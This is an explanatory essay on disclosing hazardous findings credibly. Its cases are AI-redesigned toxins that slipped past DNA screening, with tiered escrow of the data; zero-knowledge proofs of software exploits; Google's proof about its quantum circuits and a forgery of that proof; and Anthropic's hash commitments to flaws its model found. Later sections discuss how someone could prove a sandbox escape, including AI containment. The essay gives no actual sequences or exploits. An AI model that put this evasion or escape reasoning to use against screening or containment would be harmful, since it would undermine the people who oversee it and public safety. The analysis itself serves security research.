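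The original screening tools flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their natural form. They did much worse on the variants, though some tools did better than others. Wittmann said some flagged barely any of the variants that looked most likely to work. After the makers updated their software, the tools missed about 3% of variants, Science News reported.

How much that 3% matters depends on what an attacker knows. An attacker who picked a variant at random would have about a 97% chance of having the order flagged, which would draw attention to them, but one who already knew which variants the software missed would avoid that risk. The list of missed variants is therefore more dangerous than the variants alone, and the researchers later restricted it more tightly.

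In July 2026, the same group published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), giving the four tools only pieces of 5,505 sequences from the earlier study. Two tools still detected them reliably without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The group concluded that the patched tools work against the protein-design software now in wide use, but warned that they would fail if future software could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

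### Nobody made the proteins

The *Science* study shows directly that the variants got past the software, but not that any of them would have been harmful. The team worked entirely on computers and could only predict which variants would still function. A variant that had lost its function would be harmless, so letting it through would hardly count as a screening failure.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, viewed the work favourably but pointed to this limit in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. He thought laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. A software researcher can safely test an exploit on a spare machine, whereas testing one of these designs would mean making a new toxin and checking whether it is poisonous.

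In a separate study, Wittmann and other researchers avoided the problem by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They had AI redesign those proteins, made the results in a laboratory and tested whether they still worked. In the July 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues cite this as evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and evade the patched software. If toxins behave like the stand-ins, the 3% figure overstates the remaining danger. The experiment is less reassuring about the software in use in 2023, which was much easier to evade.

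Diggans also offered the reassurance that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and he thought the number of people really trying to cause harm might be "very close to zero". Twist could count only the orders it noticed, and until late 2023 it would not have noticed redesigned toxins. But it would have noticed orders for ordinary toxins, and hardly anybody seems to have tried to order one, though doing so takes no special skill.

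### Repairs first, then the paper

Horvitz first showed the ricin results to a few trusted people, some of them in government. Greg McKelvey, then head of biosecurity at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it. Another official, at the White House science office, called the finding the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity. In software, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so they have had no days to prepare for it.

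The team borrowed its procedure from the emergency response teams that handle software flaws. The makers of the major screening tools had repaired them against the ricin variants within a week or two. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months working in confidence with DNA companies and other partners to find out whether the repairs also worked for other proteins. In about July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium what it had found and where to get the updated software. A public version of the paper, with a good deal left out, followed in December 2024.

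So far this was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and a software researcher would now have published the details. The biologists could not agree whether to do that. Some of the experts they consulted thought that nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered disease could do so much damage, while others thought that nobody could build defences without it. Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

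According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz said the peer reviewers asked the team for some of the sensitive details it had withheld and its reasons for withholding them. But an attacker could also have used a description detailed enough for another laboratory to follow.

### What the custodian holds

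The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva that holds it in a form of escrow and releases it to one approved applicant at a time.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said the authors had asked what a malicious person could do with each item, and whether publishing it would make that easier. Much of what they had left out in 2024 passed this test, so they restored it in the *Science* paper. They sorted the rest into three tiers.

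| Tier | Material | How it might help someone who meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | The redesigned protein sequences | It would save them the work of generating their own |
| Second | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | It would also tell them which ones got through |
| Third | The code | It would let them produce and test more |

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Alexanian said reviewers look for reasons to refuse access rather than making applicants prove that they deserve it. Applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable employer or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons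 and invites them to reply if they disagree.

Microsoft says the team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take over the material. The rules also allow the material to be declassified once the risk has fallen. The risk could fall because screening improves enough to catch all the old variants, or because design software improves enough that anyone could quickly recreate the data. In the second case, releasing the data would do no further harm, although the world would be more dangerous than when IBBIS first restricted access.

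*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. When the paper came out, Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to other groups about handling their data the same way. IBBIS also holds the supplementary data from the July 2026 study, so at least the original team has used the arrangement twice. A published count of the requests IBBIS has granted and refused would be better evidence of how well the arrangement serves anyone else.

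### The bird-flu papers of 2012

*Science* had faced a similar choice in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods. Researchers and health officials who needed the methods would get them separately.

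No system existed for giving the missing information to responsible scientists. The editors of *Science* said their decision would depend heavily on a written plan for one, and American officials found that they couldn't set one up quickly, partly for legal reasons. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing in full after a delay. The board reversed itself in March, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The lack of an access system was only one reason for the reversal. The board had also seen revised manuscripts, and Fouchier's made his virus look less deadly than his first manuscript had.

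IBBIS had an easier task than those officials in some ways. Laboratories in every country with infected poultry might have wanted the H5N1 methods so that they could watch for dangerous mutations, while the protein data is needed mainly by people who build or test screening software. The makers of the screening tools had also fixed them before *Science* published, whereas no similar fix could protect the world from a new flu. The IBBIS arrangement therefore shows that a journal will accept restricted access when few people need the details and a fix already exists.

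### Whom the public has to trust

Outsiders have good reason to believe the gap existed, because companies that make and use the screening software put their names to a paper reporting that it had failed. This admission was against their interest, as was AMD's when it confirmed flaws in its products. Alexanian said readers also found the work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it included data that such papers often leave out.

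The same companies had strong reason to want the repairs to look good. Wittmann said that offering a solution helps avoid a knee-jerk reaction against useful tools, and Beal told The Tech that his biggest worry was people overreacting and trying to shut everything down. Neither remark suggests that anyone skewed the results. But a sceptic would most want to check how much the patched software still misses, and that requires the record of which sequences it flagged, which is in the second tier.

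A qualified sceptic can apply to see the withheld details. How much the public learns from this access depends on the confidentiality terms. If an outside group can rerun the tests and is free to announce that the repairs don't work, its silence or approval is some evidence that they do. The public learns little if the group needs permission to announce a failure.

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, might be a good example. He dismissed Microsoft's test as "weak", according to the technology site Fudzilla. With the code, he could design a harder one. But the best proof that the patched tools still fail would be a list of sequences that get past them, so he would face the same problem as the original researchers.

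He would also be applying to an interested party. Alexanian is an author of both the *Science* paper and the 2026 study, so anyone who hopes to show that the team was wrong has to request the necessary details from IBBIS, which employs one of its members. Microsoft's endowment raises a milder version of the doubt about reviewers whom the claimant pays, though it gives Microsoft less influence over IBBIS than a yearly fee would. IBBIS could largely remove both doubts by letting rejected applicants appeal to someone with no connection to the study.

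Even an impartial committee will make mistakes. It may turn away a good researcher with an unfamiliar employer, or admit someone with excellent references and bad intentions. A government could press it to refuse applicants from a rival country. Diggans told a National Academies workshop that the field needs more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. Without them, a committee under pressure has little besides its own judgement to justify its decisions.

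Opponents of restriction also worry that it slows research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post, considers a broader proposal to put biological data into security levels and suggests that it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. That would have done serious harm in 2020, when laboratories everywhere needed the same findings at once. Making screening developers wait for a committee does much less harm, particularly since the major tools already have the patch.

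The access system doesn't address a valid objection from people who would have published nothing. The paper's main finding, that AI can redesign a toxin so that screening misses it, is itself a hint, and no committee controls who reads it. Beal's view was that withholding information wouldn't stop someone who could already repeat the experiment within a few hours. The public finding mostly helps people who are nearly that skilled and hadn't thought of trying. But a DNA company that had never heard of the problem would have had no reason to update its software.

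The risk of a leak will grow as IBBIS approves more people, since each of them could lose the files or pass them on. In 2008, an accident at a single firm that knew Kaminsky's secret ended his embargo. If fifty approved users each had a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. Diggans would like a study like this one every six months, because the design tools keep improving. The companies would learn from each round whether their software still works, and IBBIS would have a newer set of sequences to guard.

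## Zero-knowledge proofs of software exploits and of Google's quantum circuits

Trail of Bits vouched for the AMD flaws and IBBIS took charge of the protein data, but the public still had to trust an organisation that had seen the secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle remove that need. Researchers first tried such proofs on software flaws that were already public. In March 2026, Google used one to protect a real secret, a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. In April a security firm forged a proof that looked better than Google's, and by June a researcher in France had published designs about as efficient as the hidden ones.

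### How an exploit becomes a checkable statement

DARPA paid for much of the software work through its SIEVE programme, whose contractors included Trail of Bits and the software research company Galois. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) describes the aim as letting technology companies and the people who find flaws talk without fear of sabotage or scorn. SIEVE's manager, Josh Baron, explained the basic idea to SC Media. He treats a piece of software as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, that outputs one if its input is a useful exploit and zero otherwise. The finder proves that she has an input that produces a one.

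Suppose she knows an input x that drives a program P into a forbidden state. The program, the forbidden states and a limit T on the number of steps are public, and x is secret. A state here means the entire contents of the computer's memory and registers after a given step. She has to prove that she knows an x and a list of states that satisfy three conditions:

s₀ = start(P, x)

sₜ₊₁ = step(sₜ) for every t from 0 to T − 1

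s_T is forbidden

The function "step" takes the processor's current state and gives the next one. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (Perez, Hennenfent and colleagues, 2021) describes how someone who has found an exploit would use this function. She runs the program with her exploit on an emulator, which is software that imitates the processor, and records every state. She keeps the record secret and proves that each state follows from the one before and that the last is forbidden. If she had no working exploit, any record ending in a forbidden state would contain at least one transition the processor could not make, and the proof would fail there.

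Checking the whole memory at every step would take far too much computation, so the finder lists only the program's memory reads and writes, then sorts them by location and time. In the sorted list, each read must return whatever the program last wrote to that location, which the checker can confirm by comparing neighbouring entries. But a dishonest finder could supply a consistent sorted list from a different run, so the finder must also prove that the sorted list has the same entries as the original. To test this, the checker picks a random number r, multiplies together (r − a) for every entry a in each list, and compares the two products. If the lists differ, the products can agree for at most as many values of r as there are entries, so an r drawn from a huge range will almost certainly reveal the difference.

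The finder and the verifier also have to agree on what counts as forbidden. Perez and colleagues point out that for many household devices, an attacker succeeds by triggering a single command, such as unlocking a door or turning on a camera. If the finder says she can make the processor run any code she likes, the verifier can choose random memory addresses and challenge her to make the processor jump to them. DARPA reported that the Trail of Bits team had proved that an undisclosed exploit would open a smart lock. The team's targets came from a hacking game in which players break into such a lock, so this was a practice exercise, but the claim is similar in form to a containment claim.

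The lock's processor is a small chip that normally runs millions of steps a second. Inside the proof it ran 30.5 steps a second, so an exploit of 12,000 steps took about seven minutes.

### Cheesecloth

Galois worked on larger programs. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a compiler of the same name that translates ordinary software into a statement of the kind above. The developers had to supply an imitation operating system and standard libraries, since real programs depend on both. Cheesecloth adds instructions that set a flag when the program does something it never should, such as writing outside its allocated memory. The finder then proves that a valid run ends with the flag set.

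Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let outsiders collect passwords and keys from servers that used the OpenSSL encryption library. Cheesecloth's developers proved the leak itself by labelling a password with the connection on which it arrived and checking whether it left on a different one. If Cheesecloth could not determine where data had come from, it did not count the data as leaked. The method therefore cannot prove every real leak, but any leak it does prove is real.

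| Program | Known flaw | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter for a games console | Memory error | 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Memory error | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | Heartbleed | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

These times, for a server with 128 processor cores, work out to between 15 and 31 steps a second, whereas an ordinary processor executes a billion or more. At the Heartbleed rate, a proof covering one second of a modern computer's work would take about two years. The technique has been getting faster, though. According to Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, the GRIT proof took 17 minutes in October 2020 and 1 minute 33 seconds in March 2024.

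Some flaws involve runs too long to check step by step. The extended *Cheesecloth* (2025) adds one of these, a denial-of-service flaw in OpenSSL, along with a cryptographic bug in the social network Secure Scuttlebutt. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* explains that verifying ten trillion steps directly would take tens or even hundreds of years. The developers used symbols in place of actual values so that a short logical argument could replace the run.

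Cheesecloth's proofs reveal an upper limit on the length of the run and, to save work, selected facts about which parts of the program ran. The prover and verifier have to be online together and exchange messages throughout the proof, so the verifier, like the reporter outside the cave, can't use a recording to convince anyone else.

Every flaw that these teams proved was already public, so nobody needed the proof to find out whether the flaw was real.

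### What Google had to hide

The owner of a bitcoin signs payments with a private key. The matching public key is visible to others, but no ordinary computer can feasibly derive the private key from it. A large quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm. No such machine exists yet, and how soon one will depends partly on the size of the calculation. Researchers measure that size in logical qubits, the units of quantum memory left after error correction, and in Toffoli gates, the basic operations that largely determine the running time.

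*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a quantum computer could find a private key from its public key with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On a scaled-up version of Google's present hardware, this would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly twenty times fewer than an earlier estimate. A machine that had done the first half of the work in advance could find the private key about nine minutes after the public key was revealed. Since Bitcoin records new transactions about every ten minutes, a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it was recorded.

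The savings came from better quantum circuits, the lists of operations a quantum computer carries out. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding the improvement about a year earlier and expecting to publish it, as he had published similar work before. This time people questioned whether that was wise. Gidney thinks there is a 10% to 50% chance that a quantum computer able to break today's cryptography will arrive within a few years. If one did, some companies, particularly hardware makers, would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and detailed circuits might help attackers more than defenders. The team decided to publish the circuits' resource requirements and a zero-knowledge proof, but keep the circuits secret.

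Babbush and colleagues defend this by comparing it to coordinated disclosure, in which people who find flaws in hardware or technical standards often wait much longer than usual to publish because the flaws are hard to repair. Replacing the cryptography of a whole currency is at least as hard. Saying nothing would also have been dangerous, since people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off preparing for it. Publishing an alarming figure without evidence could damage a currency whose value depends on public confidence. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* invited other researchers to help agree on norms for such cases. Symbolic Software (2026), an outside commentator on cryptography, called the approach reasonable in principle for a problem with no good precedent.

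Gidney and others on the team had produced the best-known estimates for attacking RSA, another widely used system, so many specialists would probably have believed the new figures without a proof. The proof mattered more for the cryptocurrency community, which Babbush and colleagues describe as habitually sceptical.

### The statement and its 9,024 tests

Google proved a statement about point addition, the arithmetic that accounts for most of the computation in breaking Bitcoin's cryptography, but did not prove that it could carry out the full attack. The statement is that Google has a circuit with a given hash, that the circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in all, and that it adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit itself. A second statement covers a circuit with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli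 gates. The gate counts are averages over the tests, because some gates run only under certain conditions.

Anybody can work out the cost of the full attack from these figures. It performs 28 point additions, each with a table lookup that costs another 3 × 2¹⁶ gates:

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

This is within Google's announced 90 million, and the second circuit comes to about 64 million, within the announced 70 million. However, the number of physical qubits and the nine-minute figure depend on hardware assumptions that no proof of this kind can cover. The proof therefore supports the claims that the circuits exist, that Google has them and that they work, but engineers still have to judge how much the circuits matter.

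To produce the proof, Google wrote a program that reads a secret circuit, simulates it on the test inputs, counts the gates and stops with an error if anything is wrong. The team ran this program inside SP1, a tool that produces a short proof that a program ran as written. Unlike Cheesecloth's exchanges, this proof is a single published file that anyone can check. The approach works only because Google's circuits belong to a restricted class that an ordinary computer can simulate. The proof's security depends on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could one day forge it, an irony that Babbush and colleagues acknowledge.

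If Google had picked the test inputs, it could have built a circuit that gave right answers on those inputs and wrong answers elsewhere. A live verifier could have chosen the inputs at random after Google had fixed its circuit, but a published file has no live verifier. Google's program therefore hashes the circuit and generates the inputs from the result, so nobody can know the inputs before choosing the circuit, and changing the circuit changes the inputs.

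If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of all inputs, it passes every test with probability

(1 − e)⁹⁰²⁴

This is about 4 in 10⁴⁰ for a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs, and about 1 in 8,000 for one that is wrong on 0.1%. Babbush and colleagues claim only that their circuits are right at least 99% of the time, and Shor's algorithm can tolerate that error rate. Even if the errors of all 28 additions added up, an attack would fail at most 28% of the time, and a thief would need about 1.4 attempts on average.

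### When the prover can try again

That calculation assumes the prover tries only one circuit. But she can change a circuit without changing what it does, for example by adding two operations that cancel each other. The new version has a different hash, which leads to different tests. She can keep generating versions in private until one passes, then publish only that one.

| Inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance that one version passes | Versions needed on average |
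|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 0.37% | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1% | 4 in 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁹ |

Retrying makes no practical difference to the 1% claim, because no one could test 10³⁹ circuits. But it does stop readers from inferring anything much stronger. Anyone who concluded from 9,024 successes that the circuit was wrong less than once in a thousand runs would be relying on the prover not to have tried a few thousand versions.

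People do search this way when they have an incentive. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) studied a public contest to improve the same sort of circuit in *ECDSA.Fail*. The contest borrowed Google's method of choosing tests, so contestants could change the tests by varying a harmless number attached to their circuits. The number could be varied in 2⁴⁸ ways, enough in theory for a circuit with an error rate of about 0.37% to pass. Of the first 400 scored changes that the contest accepted, 19 were mainly searches for a luckier set of tests. A lucky set can also lower a circuit's measured gate count, which is an average over the tests. Long and colleagues therefore retested a sample of the entries on the same 50,000 inputs and found that nearly all the answers were still right.

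Google could have ruled out retries by publishing the circuit's hash first and deriving the tests from a public random number announced later. Readers would then have had to check that Google had published only one hash, as with any commitment.

### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of its own. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a file that appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's checker accepted the file, but the real circuit needed about six million Toffoli gates and would not have worked on a quantum computer.

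The firm had exploited bugs in Google's program, not broken the cryptography. The file correctly proved that the program had accepted some secret input, but the program accepted inputs that it should have rejected. One bug let a circuit perform Toffoli gates without having them counted. Another let it erase intermediate results as an ordinary computer does, which would ruin a real quantum calculation. Google had apparently left out some routine safety checks to make the program faster, because every extra instruction adds to the computation needed to produce a proof.

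Any specialist would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates. But the forger could have chosen any total, and a modest improvement on Google's figure would have looked just like a scientific advance.

The chance of 4 in 10⁴⁰ was therefore not the chance that the proof was false, because it left out bugs in the checking program. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a hundred that someone without a real circuit could find and use such a bug. The proof then has a likelihood ratio of about 100, however strong the mathematics. That is still very good evidence, enough to raise a reader's belief from 20% to 96%. Because the remaining doubt is about the program, more test inputs would do little to reduce it compared with an outsider's careful reading of the code.

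Google got such a reading, though not in the way it had planned. It fixed the bugs and reissued the proof, and Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. The reissued proof also gives new hashes for the circuits because Google changed how it computes the hashes. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits are the same, but outsiders can confirm this only if Google publishes them.

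Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from one place to another. Readers of Google's paper didn't have to trust a panel of quantum experts, but they did have to trust a programming language, a compiler, the proof system and a few thousand lines of checking code. Few bitcoin owners could judge any of these, so most still relied on experts, though different ones.

### How long the secret lasted

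On 1 June 2026, Gidney congratulated the first person to match the hidden circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave a full design with working code. Its circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

Most of the resources used in point addition go to a particular kind of multiplication. Schrottenloher's main idea for making it more efficient is to run a classic division procedure while recording only the choices it makes, then replay the record to build the answer. This takes less memory than keeping everything at once. He credits the idea to an earlier paper. According to Gidney, Google's team had explained the technique four months before the announcement, in a paper about an unrelated quantum algorithm that also depends on multiplication. The team knew that anyone could work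 out its circuits by combining its earlier papers, and it hadn't expected them to stay secret until the end of the year.

Gidney describes secrets as contagious. To hide the better circuits completely, the team would also have had to hide a general multiplication method unrelated to any attack. Google's new paper gave further clues, since it described the structure of the attack and named the part the team had improved. Babbush and colleagues admitted that their statement revealed some of the design, but thought none of it would surprise an expert.

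Schrottenloher's paper is also the best evidence that Google reported its circuits' resource requirements truthfully. Anyone can now download circuits that need about as few resources as the hidden ones and test them on as many inputs as they like, without relying on SP1 or the program that Trail of Bits had exploited. Google's proof is still needed to show that Google had such circuits in March, which now matters mainly for deciding who was first.

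Others soon went further. Eigen Labs, a company that builds tools for the Ethereum cryptocurrency, opened the ECDSA.Fail contest in late May. More than a hundred people took part, most of them working with AI agents, and each could build on everyone else's accepted entries. Their best circuit on 26 July used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, and a later one used 1,321 qubits and 953,000 gates. The best entries draw heavily on the record-and-replay idea from Google's earlier paper.

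The contest's circuits do a slightly easier task than Google's because they add a point that is known in advance, while the full attack has to select the point during the quantum calculation. Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to make that selection, and the table gives the adapted version.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | A zero-knowledge proof |
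| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | A zero-knowledge proof |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 | A false proof that only the original checker accepts |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | The design and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | The design and code |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million | The design and code |

Long and colleagues caution that small differences between the rows mean little because the teams counted resources differently. The adapted circuit gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs.

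Other researchers tried to use as few qubits as possible, even if the circuit took much longer to run. Long and colleagues credit an 835-qubit design to Han Luo and colleagues' *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), and contestants later got down to 813. Circuits this small are slow. One with 825 qubits needed 489 million Toffoli gates for a single addition.

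### Gidney changes his mind

Gidney enjoyed publishing the proofs but no longer thinks it was the right strategy. His first reason is that refusing to share a solution attracts attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could bring a hundred times as many people to one of its problems. He mentions a public point-addition challenge that somebody was setting up as a direct result of Google's paper.

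Knowing that a solution exists can be a large part of finding it. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A zero-knowledge proof can't prevent this, because the statement it proves may itself be the most useful hint. Google's proof also gave competitors specific numbers of qubits and gates to aim for.

The last reason is the risk of coercion, because the proof hides the secret but shows who knows it, and someone who wanted the secret badly enough could beat it out of them. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to announce such knowledge if working quantum computers already existed.

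The events of 2026 support his first two reasons, though not as strongly as the dates suggest. Luo and colleagues must already have been working on the problem, because their paper appeared only days after Google's. Schrottenloher needed Google's earlier papers, but might have made the same connection without any announcement. Some of the progress would have happened without the announcement, though nobody can say how much.

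The clearest argument against keeping Google's circuits secret is how long the secrecy would have had to last. Nobody can use the circuits until someone builds a quantum computer that can run them, so two months of secrecy protected nobody. American standards officials have proposed phasing out the vulnerable cryptography after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Kaminsky's 13 days of secrecy gave many operators time to install a patch, but Google would have had to keep its circuits secret for years.

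Open publication would also have let others check and improve the work immediately. Trail of Bits points out that a proof can prompt people to start repairs but cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also learn from the details.

Google's original choice still looks sensible given what the team knew in March, because it could publish the circuits later but could never retract them. The proof also gave the public credible figures on the first day, which helped defenders whether or not the circuits stayed secret. It probably did some good compared with silence, or with a bare claim that skeptics could have dismissed as scaremongering. Gidney calls the benefits negligible, but he is comparing the proof with full publication.

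His reasons apply differently to an exploit that works today. An attacker can use a sandbox escape the day he learns it, but the developer may be able to fix it within a week. In that case, keeping it secret for two months would be long enough. Coercion becomes a more serious worry because the secret is worth stealing immediately.

### What could be proved about a box

A sandbox is a program that runs other programs while restricting what they can touch. If its code is public, a claim that something can get out of it has the same form as the claims that Cheesecloth handles:

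> I know a program that, when run inside version 3.1 of this sandbox, changes a protected location outside the sandbox within two million steps to a value the verifier chose.

The verifier's value serves the same purpose as the random number stored outside the box in the earlier test. Because she picks it after the prover can no longer change the exploit, the prover can't rely on an accident that writes one particular value. The exploit would have to take her value as an instruction and carry it out.

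Two million steps is not many more than the Heartbleed proof covered, and a proof of that size would take a day or two at Cheesecloth's 2023 speed. A prover can shorten the run by starting from a published snapshot of the machine taken just before the secret program begins, which leaves out the computer's startup. Cheesecloth's developers did something similar with FFmpeg when they separated the work that depended only on public settings. A larger obstacle is having to model everything underneath the sandbox, because an escape may depend on the operating system, the processor and the exact timing of events. In 2021, Perez and colleagues still listed realistic operating environments as future work.

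The verifier would also have to trust the model and the checking program, and the forged proof shows why she should be careful. People who can break out of sandboxes are good at finding inputs that make software misbehave, and the checker is software that takes a secret input from such a person. A bluffer with those skills might find it easier to fool the checker than to escape the sandbox. Before anyone relied on such a proof, the sandbox's maker would want several outsiders to attack the checker, preferably for a reward.

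Even a sound proof would reveal that a particular version has a hole that a run of a certain length can reach. The ECDSA.Fail contest suggests that people with AI agents might then search the same public code for the hole, and a computer could confirm at once when they had found it. The prover could reveal less by stating a looser limit on the number of steps, but the proof would take longer to produce. Sending the proof privately to the software's maker would be safest. This would suit a finder who fears that the maker will ignore her, or take the details and refuse to pay, but the public would learn nothing.

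The proof shows that a suitable program exists and that the prover knows it, but it doesn't show that an AI would ever find the exploit. To show that a given model would write the program by itself, the prover would have to include the model's own calculations in the run, and a large model performs billions of operations for every word it produces.

Many containment gaps don't fit the form. In a live network, an escape may pass through machines that belong to other people, run private code and change from day to day. A prover could prove something about a simplified network, but readers would have to take her word that the real one behaves the same way. A flaw in a chip may depend on heat or voltage, which a model of the chip's logic leaves out. The protein study included claims that fit the form and claims that don't. A company could in principle prove that a hidden sequence gets past a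 published screening program, but it couldn't prove in the same way that the resulting protein would poison anyone, because that depends on biology rather than software.

A human gatekeeper is the hardest case, because no one can write down the function "step" for a person. If the AI-box gatekeeper had signed each message with a digital key, the AI player could still have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that he held a signed conversation of at least two hours that ended with a release, without revealing any of the messages. But that would have established only that the gatekeeper typed the words, which he had already admitted in public, and not why he typed them.

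## Claude Mythos Preview: hash commitments to thousands of unpublished flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in the world's most widely used software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, because attackers could use it too. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so they could describe only a few. Anthropic published a few hashes that month to support its claim, which was much bigger than Google's. Publishing a hash takes a single command, whereas Google needed specialist software to prove that it had its circuits.

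### Fifteen hashes

Anthropic's April post contains 15 hashes, covering about a dozen of those thousands of flaws. Eight are hashes of demonstration code and seven are hashes of written reports. The flaws are in web browsers, operating systems, a smartphone's lock screen, cryptography libraries and a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers.

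A reader who gets the document can run it through SHA-3, the public hash function Anthropic used, and compare the resulting 56 characters with those in the post. If Anthropic had changed even a comma since April, the two strings would not match.

A match would prove that Anthropic had the text by 7 April, but not that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A report could also describe a flaw that doesn't exist, or one that a person found without the model. To check that a flaw was real, somebody would have to run the demonstration code on the software as it stood in April. A sceptic could also have accepted all 15 documents in advance and still doubted the claim that there were thousands of flaws.

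On 17 July, 101 days after publication, the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. Anthropic had not broken its promise, since the deadline even for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August, and it had not said when it reported each one. Some of the flaws have probably become public elsewhere. Anthropic has since listed a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that seems to fit the April description. But a new write-up of the same flaw has a different hash, so only the original document can confirm what Anthropic had in April.

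### The evidence anyone could examine

Carlini and colleagues described three newly found flaws in full. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in the video tool FFmpeg was less serious. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers, and the model wrote a working exploit for it without help. Any competent programmer could check these accounts against the public code. They are good evidence that the model could find flaws that experts had overlooked for at least 16 years, but three successes don't show how often it failed. The OpenBSD search alone took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000.

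About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, also had access to the model through Project Glasswing and could try it on their own software. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, they first had to sign confidentiality agreements. In April, therefore, the public knew which organisations had seen the model at work but heard little about the results. Tech Brew reported that the partners had asked for the agreements and that Anthropic relaxed them in May.

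### What 198 reviewed reports can support

Anthropic also paid security contractors to check reports by hand before it sent them out. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports, rating each flaw's severity as low, medium, high or critical. Their rating matched the model's in 89% of the reports and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these rates held for the other findings, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

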